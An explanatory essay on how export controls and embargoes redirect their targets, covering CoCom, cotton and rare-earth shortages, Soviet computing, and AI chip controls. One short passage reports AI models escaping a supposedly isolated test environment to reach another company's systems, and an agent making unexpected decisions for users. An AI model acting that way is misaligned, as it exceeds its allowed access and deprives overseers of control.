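# How technology embargoes redirect their targets, and what this means for AI chip controls

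## What technology denial is and how a target can respond

Technology denial means deliberately keeping a technology from a state or a firm. Governments do this mainly through export controls, which forbid companies to sell listed goods, software or services abroad without a licence. They also use embargoes and pressure on foreign suppliers. The United States introduced peacetime export controls in 1949. From then until 1994, it coordinated them with its allies through a committee called CoCom, which kept advanced machinery and electronics from the Soviet bloc. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that developers use for artificial intelligence (AI). China has also limited exports of rare earths and other minerals.

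A state that cannot buy a technology often falls behind. Sometimes it builds a replacement or finds another way to the same goal, and then the denying state may know less about its rival's work and have fewer means of stopping it. A rival that took a new path after an embargo may have been heading there anyway, so it takes some care to judge whether the embargo caused the change.

Denial is only one way to handle a dangerous technology. CISSM's *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2023), from a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes four approaches that governments have used, three of which deny access. The fourth is cooperative and tries to influence whether other states want the technology. Denial also has drawbacks for the state that imposes it. In a 1958 definition quoted by The Foreign Service Journal (2025),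 the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling said that export controls should weaken another country's military enough to justify all their drawbacks, including any loss of the denying country's own strength.

### What denial is for

A modest aim of technology denial is to delay an adversary and raise its costs. In *Trade Controls are a Limited Tool of Foreign Policy* (CNAS, 2020), William Reinsch writes that no control can keep an adversary from everything it needs. A good one can make the adversary take ten years to acquire a technology instead of five and pay ten times its budget, while the denying state uses the extra time to get further ahead. Reinsch adds that for decades Washington sold older technology and kept its rivals a generation or two behind, which also kept them reliant on American products.

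A more ambitious goal of technology denial is to keep a lasting lead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two objectives for the chip rules that followed: American technological leadership and making it harder for China's military to use AI.

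Governments can also use technology controls as bargaining leverage. In 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the limits on one Nvidia chip a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) quoted the remark in a letter of protest, arguing that Congress wrote the controls to protect national security and that the United States would lose its credibility with allies by trading them away. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) blames the form of the rules for this kind of drift from security to bargaining. Officials had only thresholds of computing power, which are easy to bargain over, and no working definition of the AI misuse they wanted to prevent.

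These aims conflict. If a rival gets the technology five years late, the policy has succeeded if it was meant to cause delay but failed if it was meant to keep a lasting lead. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* therefore holds that denial can be judged only against the denying state's own objectives. Leverage is the most fragile aim, because it lasts only while the target still wants the item. When the United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China in 2025, Beijing moved funding to local suppliers, and CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that the urgency did not fade when Washington lifted the ban a few weeks later. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds the same problem with the later American hope of keeping China dependent on American AI products, because Beijing had already committed itself to self-reliance.

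### How a target can respond

A target has roughly six options, and it can combine them.

- Going without: the target gives up the capability or makes do with much less. North Korea, cut off from modern chipmaking, gets by on smuggled old chips and domestic production that Goswami puts decades behind.
- Smuggling: the target obtains the denied item illegally. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules to sell the Soviet Union milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts.
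- Buying elsewhere: the target finds a supplier outside the embargo. Pakistan turned to China and North Korea for nuclear and missile technology.
- Substitution: the target replaces the item with another that does the same job. Europe built the Galileo navigation satellites because the United States could switch off GPS, an example that Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, use.
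- Invention: the target develops a method or material that it did not have before. Japan worked out recycling methods and alternative materials after China limited rare earth exports in 2010.
- Divergence: the target pursues the same goal by a different kind of technology. A state that cannot buy a supercomputer can link many small computers.

Smuggling is usually underrated in arguments about ingenuity, but a small amount of it can undo a large embargo. According to Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), the Soviet Union paid $17 million for nine milling machines, after which the range at which American crews could detect its submarines fell from a hundred miles to about five. The US Department of Defense estimated that compensating for this would cost $30 billion. That figure is probably an upper bound on the cost of the smuggling, since the machines may not account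 for all of the quieting, but even a tenth of it would be far more than the Soviet Union paid.

The line between substitution and divergence also matters for detection, because inspectors and customs officers look for particular things. A home-made copy of a denied machine still needs similar parts and a similar building, and leaves similar traces, while a different kind of technology may share none of these.

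### Three meanings of "less controllable"

When people warn that denying technology to a rival makes the rival harder to control, they may mean that the denying state sees less of what the rival is doing, that it has less left to withhold, or that the rival itself has trouble overseeing what it has built.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) supplies the standard vocabulary for the first two. A state with authority over the hubs of a global network can gather information from what passes through them (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect). A state does not always have both powers. The United States and its allies have both over financial messaging, but the United States can only watch internet traffic, because it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states.

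A country can also depend on another for several layers of its technology. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) ranks American jurisdiction over the companies that operate data centres abroad as perhaps the second most far-reaching means of influencing foreign AI, after controls on chip technology. A country that replaced the controlled chips but still rented space from an American operator would escape the chip controls but not American jurisdiction. If it escaped both, American influence might rest on diplomacy.

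The third meaning depends on a few AI terms. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. Training sets a model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model. Graphics processors, or GPUs, are the standard chips for both training and inference because the work is largely matrix multiplication (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). An agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many steps. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

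A developer can fail to restrain an agent it owns. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI warned users that its Kimi K3 model may make unexpected decisions on their behalf when instructions are ambiguous. In the same month OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski attributed that episode to human failures of containment. OpenAI was under no chip embargo, so trouble of this third kind in a Chinese laboratory would not by itself suggest that export controls caused it.

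Each loss can occur without the others. Galileo ended Europe's dependence on GPS, but its satellites are not hidden. The smuggled milling machines were hidden from Western governments, but the Soviet Union still relied on Western industry for them. An erratic agent may run on imported chips in a data centre at a publicly known location. Two losses can also occur together. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) used the history of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries to conclude that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons. Kemp also notes that a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect. An outside state then has no supply to cut off and no clear view of the programme.

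### Four tests

To show that denial redirected a target, and that the new direction was worse for control, a case has to pass four tests.

1. Did the target want the denied item? A state that had already decided to build its own lost little by the refusal. Motives matter to the remedy as well: Kemp argues that policymakers must now work on the demand for nuclear weapons.
2. Did denial change the target's route, and not only its pace? The best evidence is a plan from before the denial, or a comparison with similar states that could still buy.
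3. Did the new route work well enough? The standard is the target's own purpose. Soviet technology trailed American technology from the 1970s and still sustained a dangerous military.
4. Was the new route harder to see or restrain, and for whom?

The answers for satellite navigation are mixed. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Other countries clearly wanted the service, so the first test is easily met. On the second, the threat of denial gave Europe a reason to duplicate a system it could otherwise have used for free, but China and Russia might well have wanted their own military satellites regardless, and Russia revived an existing system, GLONASS. The replacements work, though they cost tens of billions of dollars, and they took away a source of American leverage without hiding anything.

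A target's failure to catch up needs as much scrutiny as its success. The Soviet Union lagged in electronics under CoCom, but its economy also absorbed foreign technology badly even when it obtained it, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that the two effects are difficult to separate.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a state can acquire a capability by two routes. Route A costs 100 and is visible to foreign observers, while Route B costs 160 and is hidden from them. Without interference, the state chooses A. Denial doubles the cost of A to 200, so the state switches to B, spending 60 per cent more than it first planned, and foreign observers can no longer see its work.

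| Situation | Cost of A | Cost of B | The target's choice | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 100 | 160 | A, for 100 | Yes |
| Mild denial | 150 | 160 | A, for 150 | Yes |
| Strict denial | 200 | 160 | B, for 160 | No |
| Strict denial, target will pay at most 150 | 200 | 160 | Gives up | Nothing to see |

The cheapest alternative limits the cost that denial can impose. Moving from mild to strict denial makes the target pay only 10 more, and the denying state can no longer observe the programme. But the same strict policy succeeds completely against a target with a smaller budget. A denying state that does not know the price of B or its rival's budget cannot tell which result it will get.

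Two changes to the example matter for real cases. Suppose that 90 of the 160 is a one-off development cost. Once the target has spent it, continuing with B costs only 70, so the target will stay with B even if the denial is lifted and A costs 100 again. Alternatively, suppose that the target valued secrecy at 70 from the start. Then B was always the better choice and the target would have taken it without an embargo, so the case fails the second test even if the timing looks suspicious.

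### One account of when denial works

Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, sorts denial efforts by how much of the supply chain the denying state controls and how far other supplier states cooperate. Denial works best with both, and nuclear technology is the model case. When a state has control but other suppliers don't cooperate, as with the American limits on supercomputers for India in the 1990s, denial works until the target builds its own or finds other partners. The states in the Australia Group coordinate their restrictions on biotechnology, but they don't control the supply chain because too many people can make the materials. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s had neither control nor cooperation, since any competent programmer could write the software.

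The second grid groups targets by their own research capacity and their access to other partners. India had both in space technology and developed a competitive launch industry. In nuclear technology it had the research capacity but few partners, and mastering the full fuel cycle took decades and a great deal of money. In chips, North Korea had neither the research capacity nor the partners.

The scheme is useful for asking the right questions early, but its boxes are less firm than they look. Nuclear denial sits in the box for maximum effectiveness, yet India got the bomb anyway. Goswami places the current chip controls on China under weak cooperation in one passage and appears to place them under strong cooperation in another. Cooperation can also decay while a regime is running. Toshiba turned Soviet buyers away until it learned that French firms were selling them similar machines. Both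 grids measure whether the target gets the capability, which covers the third test but not the fourth, so denial could count as a failure even though the target remained in plain sight.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Many of Goswami's cases come from India, a large country with a strong scientific base that eventually succeeded. Successful workarounds produce rockets, companies and official histories, while abandoned projects leave few records, if any. Anyone who collects famous examples will therefore conclude that denial nearly always backfires. Secret workarounds cause a smaller error in the other direction, because they make the embargo appear to have worked. Goswami calls the denial of nuclear technology to Iraq in the 1980s "a total win", which is hard to reconcile with the enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered there after the 1991 Gulf War.

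## Cotton, spinning and rare earths: three cut-offs that economists have measured

Economists partly avoid the bias towards famous successes by comparing groups that a single cut-off hit hard with groups it barely affected. If the two followed similar trends before the cut-off and diverged afterwards, the cut-off is the most likely cause. Three studies have done this for British mills that lost American cotton in the 1860s, French regions that lost cheap British yarn under Napoleon, and manufacturers outside China that lost cheap rare earths in 2010. Although none of these goods was a weapon or a computer, the studies are useful here because they measure whether a shortage changes what people build and invent, while most histories of embargoes offer only arguments about this.

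### The theory of directed technical change

In the theory of directed technical change, inventors choose which problems to work on based on what is profitable, so a shortage of one input can steer invention. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, described two opposing forces. Suppose manufacturers use inputs A and B, and A becomes scarce. Goods made with A become more expensive, which makes machines for producing them more valuable (the price effect). But there is also less A to process, so inventors will sell fewer of these machines (the market size effect).

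Which force wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily users switch between the two inputs. If A becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to B, and users respond by cutting their use of A relative to B by 2 per cent, σ is 2. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. In its simplest form the theory gives

T = k × S^(σ − 1)

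where S is the supply of A relative to B, T is the level of technology for using A relative to the technology for using B, and k is a constant. When σ is above 1, a fall in S lowers T, and inventors turn to the input that is still plentiful. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the same fall raises T, and inventors work on getting more out of the scarce input.

The long-run price of A relative to B follows the same pattern, with σ − 2 in place of σ − 1. When the elasticity is above 2, the plentiful input oddly ends up more expensive, relative to the scarce one, than it was before the shortage, because new machines have raised demand for it by more than its supply has grown.

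In the example below, the supply of A halves relative to B, and every ratio starts at 1.

| σ | Technology for A relative to B | Price of A relative to B, before any invention | The same price, after invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.50 |

Except where σ is exactly 1, invention softens the shortage, but how far the target escapes the supplier depends on whether it has a good substitute. If it does, it moves away from the denied input altogether and the supplier loses its leverage. Otherwise, it learns to use less of the input but still has to buy some.

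### British mills and Indian cotton

In 1860 British mills bought 77 per cent of their raw cotton from the American South and 17 per cent from India. When the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. The Confederate government also withheld cotton, hoping to force Britain to intervene. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

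India was the only other large supplier, and its cotton was hard to use. The seeds were small and clung to the fibre, and the saw gins that Americans used to remove seeds tended to cut Indian fibres to pieces. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight.

Hanlon's *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (2014, published in *Econometrica* in 2015) used about 1,500 printed pages of British patent records from 1855 to 1876 to test whether inventors responded to these particular faults. Hanlon identified 22 kinds of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton, three of which dealt with the main difficulties of Indian cotton: gins, openers and scutchers (which loosened and beat the packed fibre), and carding machines (which removed dirt). Hanlon compared these three with the other 19 because the war and the slump affected those too.

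Before the war, the three kinds of machine accounted for 4 to 6 per cent of these patents. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war, peaking in 1863, and had fallen back to 6 per cent by 1867. Relative to the other machines, patenting in the three kinds roughly tripled. The easy improvements came first. Carding machines needed only modified parts, and one manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow of Bolton, took orders to alter at least 1,085 of them. Gins often needed a completely new design, and gin patents did not peak until 1863 and 1864. Dobson & Barlow appears to have made no gins before the war, but it then went through four designs in four years.

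The machines seem to have worked. Hanlon roughly calculates that British mills wasted 22 per cent of the weight of their Indian cotton in 1862 but between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent by 1866–68, while waste from other cotton hardly changed.

Prices then moved as the theory predicts for close substitutes. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when mills had to use large quantities of an inferior material. Its relative price recovered from October 1862 and stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874, even though India's share of British imports had risen from 17 per cent in 1860 to 74 per cent in 1862. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but these supplies were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

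Only three kinds of machine received the treatment, which weakens the statistical evidence. Hanlon tried every possible set of three among the 22, and almost none produced so large an effect by chance. In a more cautious test, the overall rise is still significant at the 5 per cent level, but the rise in valuable patents (those whose owners paid to renew them after three years) is not. The timing of the price evidence is also a problem, because the recovery began before the gin patents peaked. Hanlon answers that many carding and opening patents already existed by then, and that traders had reason to anticipate better machines because they could store cotton for up to a year.

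The theory's quantitative fit is also uncertain. An earlier estimate put the elasticity of substitution between the two cottons at 1.96, while Hanlon's own imprecise estimates put it above 5.5. At 5.5, the formula implies that doubling the relative supply of Indian cotton would eventually multiply its relative price by about eleven, but no such increase occurred. A value near 2 fits much better. Hanlon also accepts that learning by doing could explain the pattern, because firms that switched to building machines for Indian cotton may have improved them through practice.

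Denying Britain cotton failed as leverage, since Britain stayed out of the war. It also did not redirect the British industry permanently, as India's share of British cotton imports fell back to its pre-war level by the late 1870s. Hanlon suggests that the lasting beneficiaries of the new machines may have been spinners in continental Europe, Japan, China and India, who depended more on Indian cotton and bought their machinery from British firms.

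### French spinning behind Napoleon's blockade

The French case began with a true technology embargo. Britain, which had mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of engineers and skilled workers until 1843. The French government evaded the ban by employing industrial spies and paying the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, and a mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain. Even so, France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies in 1790, compared with 18,000 in Britain. At the start of the Napoleonic blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

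Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, attributes the lag partly to know-how that workers learned on the job and that blueprints didn't contain, and partly to competition from cheap British yarn. The Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815 removed much of that competition. In 1806 Napoleon barred British goods from the Continent to damage Britain's economy. France therefore lost British yarn through its own government's decision, so the shock resembles a protective tariff more than an embargo by a supplier.

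The blockade's effect can be measured because it was more effective in some places than others. French troops could often close the North Sea coast, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and from 1808 a Spanish rising against French rule opened Spain to British traders. Juhász used *Lloyd's List*, a newspaper that recorded ships' movements, to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department before and during the wars. If a kilometre by sea is counted as 0.15 of a kilometre by land, the average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. The increase was much greater in the north, which had lost its short Channel crossing, than in the south, where smuggled goods came in much as they always had.

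Juhász then counted mechanical spindles in each department in 1803 and 1812, using handwritten surveys by local officials. Spinning grew most where British yarn had become hardest to get. The difference in growth between a department with a fairly small shock (the 25th percentile) and one with a fairly large shock (the 75th) was about equal to an average department's entire capacity at the end of the blockade. The pattern is more persuasive because it differed from the earlier geography. Before the blockade, the largest concentration of spindles was in the south, according to the American Economic Association, which published the final version of the paper.

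The gains outlasted the wars. For each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The 2015 version also reports higher labour productivity among firms in the favoured regions, which the published abstract doesn't mention. The published version, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018), finds that these regions had higher industrial output per head up to the second half of the nineteenth century, "but not later".

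A comparison between French regions cannot establish that France as a whole caught up with Britain, and we have good reason to doubt that it did. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus 2016), a critique by a pseudonymous writer on economic history, points out that French cotton was still strikingly backward around 1860. Hand-powered spinning lasted longer than in Britain, and French mills ran few spindles per worker. France also kept protecting its industry after 1815, so the later growth does not show the effect of a temporary shock alone. Juhász acknowledges the tariffs but replies that French cotton exports rose substantially after the wars, both in absolute terms and relative to British exports. That suggests that some French firms had become competitive, though not that the industry as a whole had. A smaller weakness is that many firms in 1803 reported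 only their machines, so Juhász had to estimate the number of spindles.

French mills adopted the British way of spinning rather than inventing their own, so the blockade changed only where and how fast the technology spread. The study cannot measure the effect of Britain's ban on exporting machines, because the ban applied equally to every French region. But while British yarn was cheap, few French owners had reason to struggle with unfamiliar machinery, and the ban kept France well behind. Once yarn became expensive, French spinning expanded even though the ban was still in force. This sequence suggests that a state that wants to keep a rival from building an industry may do better to withhold the tools and keep selling the product than to withhold both.

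That inference has limits, because a spinning jenny was easy to copy and an early model cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. Juhász also warned, in an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), that firms now move technology and people across borders far more easily, and that the case for protecting a young industry applies only to countries behind the technological frontier.

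### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, lighting and electronics. China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, and in September, during a dispute over a fishing boat, it reportedly stopped shipments to Japan. Prices rose between tenfold and forty-five-fold, depending on the element. China lifted the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

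Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied the industries that buy rare earths. They calculated how much each industry used of five elements, directly or through its suppliers, and how hard those elements are to replace chemically. They also gathered about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths. A language model assigned each patent to an industry and identified those describing ways to use rare earths more efficiently or do without them. One example is a South Korean position sensor, redesigned to work without a rare-earth magnet, whose patent gives the recent rise in rare-earth prices as a reason.

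Exposed and unexposed industries outside China followed similar trends until 2010 and then diverged. In the March 2026 revision of the paper, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4 per cent more of these patents after the restrictions, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points faster each year. In China, where rare earths remained plentiful, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The export effect was strong in Japan and Europe but indistinguishable from zero in the United States.

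The elasticities fit the theory. Rare earths and labour are complements in most of the industries, with an elasticity as low as 0.77 in transport equipment, and inventors in those industries worked on saving the scarce input. British inventors in the 1860s, by contrast, had mostly worked on the plentiful input.

The boom in electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare-earth magnets, would have attracted research even without the restrictions, but it is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Alfaro and colleagues control for demand and for each industry's total patenting, and they compare each industry with its Chinese counterpart, which should have benefited from the same boom. The surge in rare-earth patents also faded after 2015, when the restrictions ended but the boom continued.

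The export result is easier to misread because it compares industries with one another. An industry can gain relative to the others even if exports fall in all of them. To estimate the absolute effect, the economists built a model of world trade in which China's policy acts like a tax that triples the price of rare earths outside China.

| Change in consumption | If technology had stayed fixed | With the invention that followed |
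|---|---|---|
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% |

In the simulation, invention removed roughly three quarters of both the foreign losses and China's gain. Alfaro and colleagues write in the paper's summary on the National Bureau of Economic Research website that technological adjustment "offsets" the losses, which implies a larger effect. The losses were tiny to begin with. The economists set one of the simulation's parameters to reproduce the patent surge they had already measured, so the simulation is not independent evidence that invention responded.

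China has since restricted rare earths again, on a larger scale. In April 2025 it limited exports of six rare earths and the magnets made from them, in response to American tariffs. By October its controls applied to every country. They covered products made abroad, manufacturing tools, technical information and help from Chinese nationals, according to IFP (2025), an American think tank. The trade and patent data that Alfaro and colleagues use end in 2018, so their estimates cannot capture the response to these controls. They do simulate the earlier policy with world use of rare earths doubled, to roughly its 2025 level, and China's gain rises only from 0.030 to 0.034 per cent.

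That simulation probably understates the pressure the new controls can exert, because it treats the policy as a tax on materials. The 2025 rules also withhold the equipment and expertise that other countries need to process their own ore. Five years of earlier restrictions produced a measurable wave of inventions that save rare earths, but the world went on to use far more of them. China still dominated processing, so the targeted countries remained dependent and China kept enough leverage to impose controls again.

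### Complete cut-offs and hidden routes

All three groups of buyers had an alternative. British mills had Indian cotton, French owners had a cheap machine to copy, and manufacturers could redesign a motor or a sensor. None of them was completely cut off. Some American cotton reached Britain in every year of the war, smugglers brought British yarn into France through Malta and Gibraltar, and China kept exporting rare earths under its quotas. The difference between a partial and a complete cut-off matters most for complements, where a product needs at least some of the input. Inventors can make a reduced supply go further, but greater efficiency does not help when the supply is zero. The target then has to find a different kind of technology or give up, and these studies do not measure how often each happens. Alfaro and colleagues come closest, but they count designs that use less rare earth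 together with designs that use none, so their figures do not separate more efficient use from a change of technology.

The economists also did not measure whether the new route was harder for an outside state to see or restrain. The rare-earth model bears on restraint, since invention cut China's gains from its monopoly and with them some of its leverage. Their methods can reveal very little about visibility, because they rely on public patents and on spindle counts by French officials who could walk into the mills. Mill owners and carmakers had no reason to hide their work from the state that had cut them off, but a government building a forbidden weapon does, and it files no patents. Evidence about such programmes comes from inspectors, intelligence services and people who worked on them, and it rarely allows a comparison as clean as 3 kinds of machine against 19.

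## Soviet computers under the Western embargo

Evidence on Soviet computing comes mainly from declassified CIA assessments and engineers' recollections. The Soviet Union designed capable computers in the 1950s and 1960s. It then chose an American design for its main series and spent two decades producing copies that appeared years after the originals. Historians disagree about how much of this delay the embargo caused.

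### What CoCom restricted

CoCom operated without a treaty. Delegates from the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to negotiate lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, software and telecommunications equipment. A government could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach the military. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. The United States also refused fewer than 5 per cent of licence applications for exports to the Soviet Union in 1978, according to Tova Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*. That figure probably understates the effect of the controls, since companies had little reason to apply for licences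 they expected to be refused.

From the late 1970s, American officials worried less about finished machines and more about the knowledge needed to make them. They also attached conditions to sales of the most powerful computers. *High-Performance Computing*, a chapter by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists in a 1994 National Academies volume, describes the American safeguards plan for supercomputers. Operators had to keep the machine off all networks, record what each program did and inspect the logs daily. These conditions gave the seller some view of the buyer's work, which it would not have had if the buyer had used a domestically built computer.

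### The decision to copy IBM

IBM's System/360, released in the mid-1960s, was a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same programs. Soviet models were mostly incompatible with one another. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the BESM-6, the most advanced of them, used six-bit units for text and data, the Minsk-32 used seven-bit units, and IBM used eight-bit units.

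In 1966 the Soviet economic plan called for a series of compatible computers, named Ryad ("row"). Vladimir Levin, the engineer who led its pilot project, describes its origins in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. In January 1967 a commission decided that the new machines should reproduce their foreign model exactly, so that they could run its existing software. Levin recalls that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write comparable system software. The ministry offered him the project in February because Sergei Lebedev's institute, which had designed the BESM-6, was sceptical of the IBM approach.

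Soviet officials also considered alternatives to IBM as a model. Some preferred a French partnership, which came to nothing. Until the end of 1969 the government also considered buying licences from Britain's ICL or Germany's Siemens, whose machines resembled IBM's and cost less. The foreign currency did not arrive in time, and political conflicts kept disrupting relations with the West. The American embargo ruled out IBM as a supplier, but information about its design was available in translated IBM manuals sold in Soviet bookshops.

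In the history thesis *Minding the Gap* (2010), Cappiello argues that the turning point came when the controls were loosened. The United States began to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe, and within months, in 1967, the Soviet government moved resources from domestic research to foreign licences and hardware. On this account, access to Western technology harmed Soviet computing more than the embargo did, much as cheap British yarn had discouraged French spinners. But the argument relies heavily on timing, and the plan for a compatible series was already a year old. *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov's 2025 study of declassified Soviet archives, offers a domestic explanation. By 1967 Soviet leaders had accepted that their earlier efforts to speed up computer production had failed, and they ignored the alternatives that leading scientists proposed.

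Native Soviet computer design survived the decision to copy IBM computers, mainly in high-performance computing, while the copies took over general-purpose work. The BESM-6 was still the most popular Soviet computer in the early 1970s, and Levin admits in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that the promoters of the IBM copies had to work out a "new philosophy" to justify them against it. Lebedev's institute went on to develop the El'brus, a powerful machine with several processors. Cappiello's further claim that the decision crippled native computer science almost immediately therefore goes too far.

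### Why the copies came late

The Ryad machines used IBM's instructions and data formats, but Soviet engineers had to build them from their own parts. These parts ran at different speeds from IBM's, which made IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of software, practically useless, so Soviet programmers had to write their own. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that an East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian users failed to run an IBM program on a Soviet model. Commands stayed in English, and some operators worked with a dictionary. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them.

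The ES-1050, the most powerful of the early models, had 12-layer circuit boards, while American designers typically used no more than four layers for the same job. The CIA suspected that its designers had followed Western articles praising such boards without realising that production problems had since discouraged American engineers from using them. The machine's circuits also ran extremely hot, and some installations reportedly went for long periods barely working.

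The CIA put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to grow, with Soviet-bloc machines of the late 1980s matching Western ones of the early 1970s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports American leads ranging from at least three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. These figures compare dates of first delivery, so they leave out differences in quality and volume. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

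### Many slow processors

Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western factories were putting over a million on a chip by the early 1990s. Goodman and colleagues write that Soviet designers concentrated on parallel machines, which divide a calculation among many processors working at the same time, partly to compensate for slow components. They also write that Soviet designers explored nearly as broad a range of designs as the West, though in less depth.

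The method works well only if the calculation divides cleanly. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence, N processors speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5 per cent of a calculation must be done in sequence, 640 processors run it only about 19 times faster than one processor. If the sequential share falls to 0.1 per cent, they run it about 390 times faster. Soviet users therefore worked hard on the mathematics and software as well as the hardware.

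| Machine | Processors | Theoretical speed per second |
|---|---|---|
| El'brus 2 (Soviet, 1985) | 1–10 | 125 million instructions |
| PS-2100 (Soviet, 1988) | 64–640 | 1.5 billion instructions |
| Cray Y-MP C-90 (American, early 1990s) | 16 | 16 billion floating-point operations |
| Intel Paragon XP-S (American, 1991) | 66–4,096 | 5–300 billion floating-point operations |

With up to 640 processors, the PS-2100 reached about a tenth of the speed of a Cray with 16. The comparison is rough because one speed is measured in instructions and the other in floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimal fractions). By then American companies were also building parallel machines, using much better chips.

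Goodman and colleagues conclude that clever design only partly made up for the weak components. The Russian co-authors thought that new algorithms and software had been "very successful for high-priority applications". They were well placed to know, since one headed computational mathematics at the nuclear weapons centre Arzamas-16, but they were also judging their own community's work. Another co-author, Vladimir Levin, had led the Ryad pilot project. In his own essay, Levin praises the PS-2000, the predecessor of the PS-2100, but regrets that the parallel processors meant to work with the IBM copies never got proper factories or enough software. The CIA similarly concluded in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for small, high-priority projects but that everyone else faced shortages.

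The embargo was only one reason for this turn to parallel machines. The Soviet Union's own security rules also barred its designers from using Western components. Soviet engineers had followed early American work on parallel computers with interest, so they might well have tried the approach anyway.

### Smuggling and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were stealing foreign technology. In 1982 a deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence services had supplied about 75 per cent of the Soviet Union's militarily significant Western technology. According to the CIA, IBM's published and proprietary technical information was more useful to the Ryad project than IBM's machines were. The effort was badly coordinated. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry use Soviet archives to show that a truck factory, military plants,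 the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

The sale of milling machines by Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, which made Soviet submarines much quieter, shows how little CoCom could do when its members failed to check their own exports. Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian items as spare parts for a civilian plant. Most smugglers routed goods through a third country, but these sellers shipped directly, and they continued to update the software at the Soviet site from 1982 to 1984. France, which had allowed a similar sale earlier, argued that its machines were only slightly above the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. Washington later imposed sanctions on the suppliers. Galeev and Sastry write that this was the only evasion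 to draw a strong American response, although other cases had directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design.

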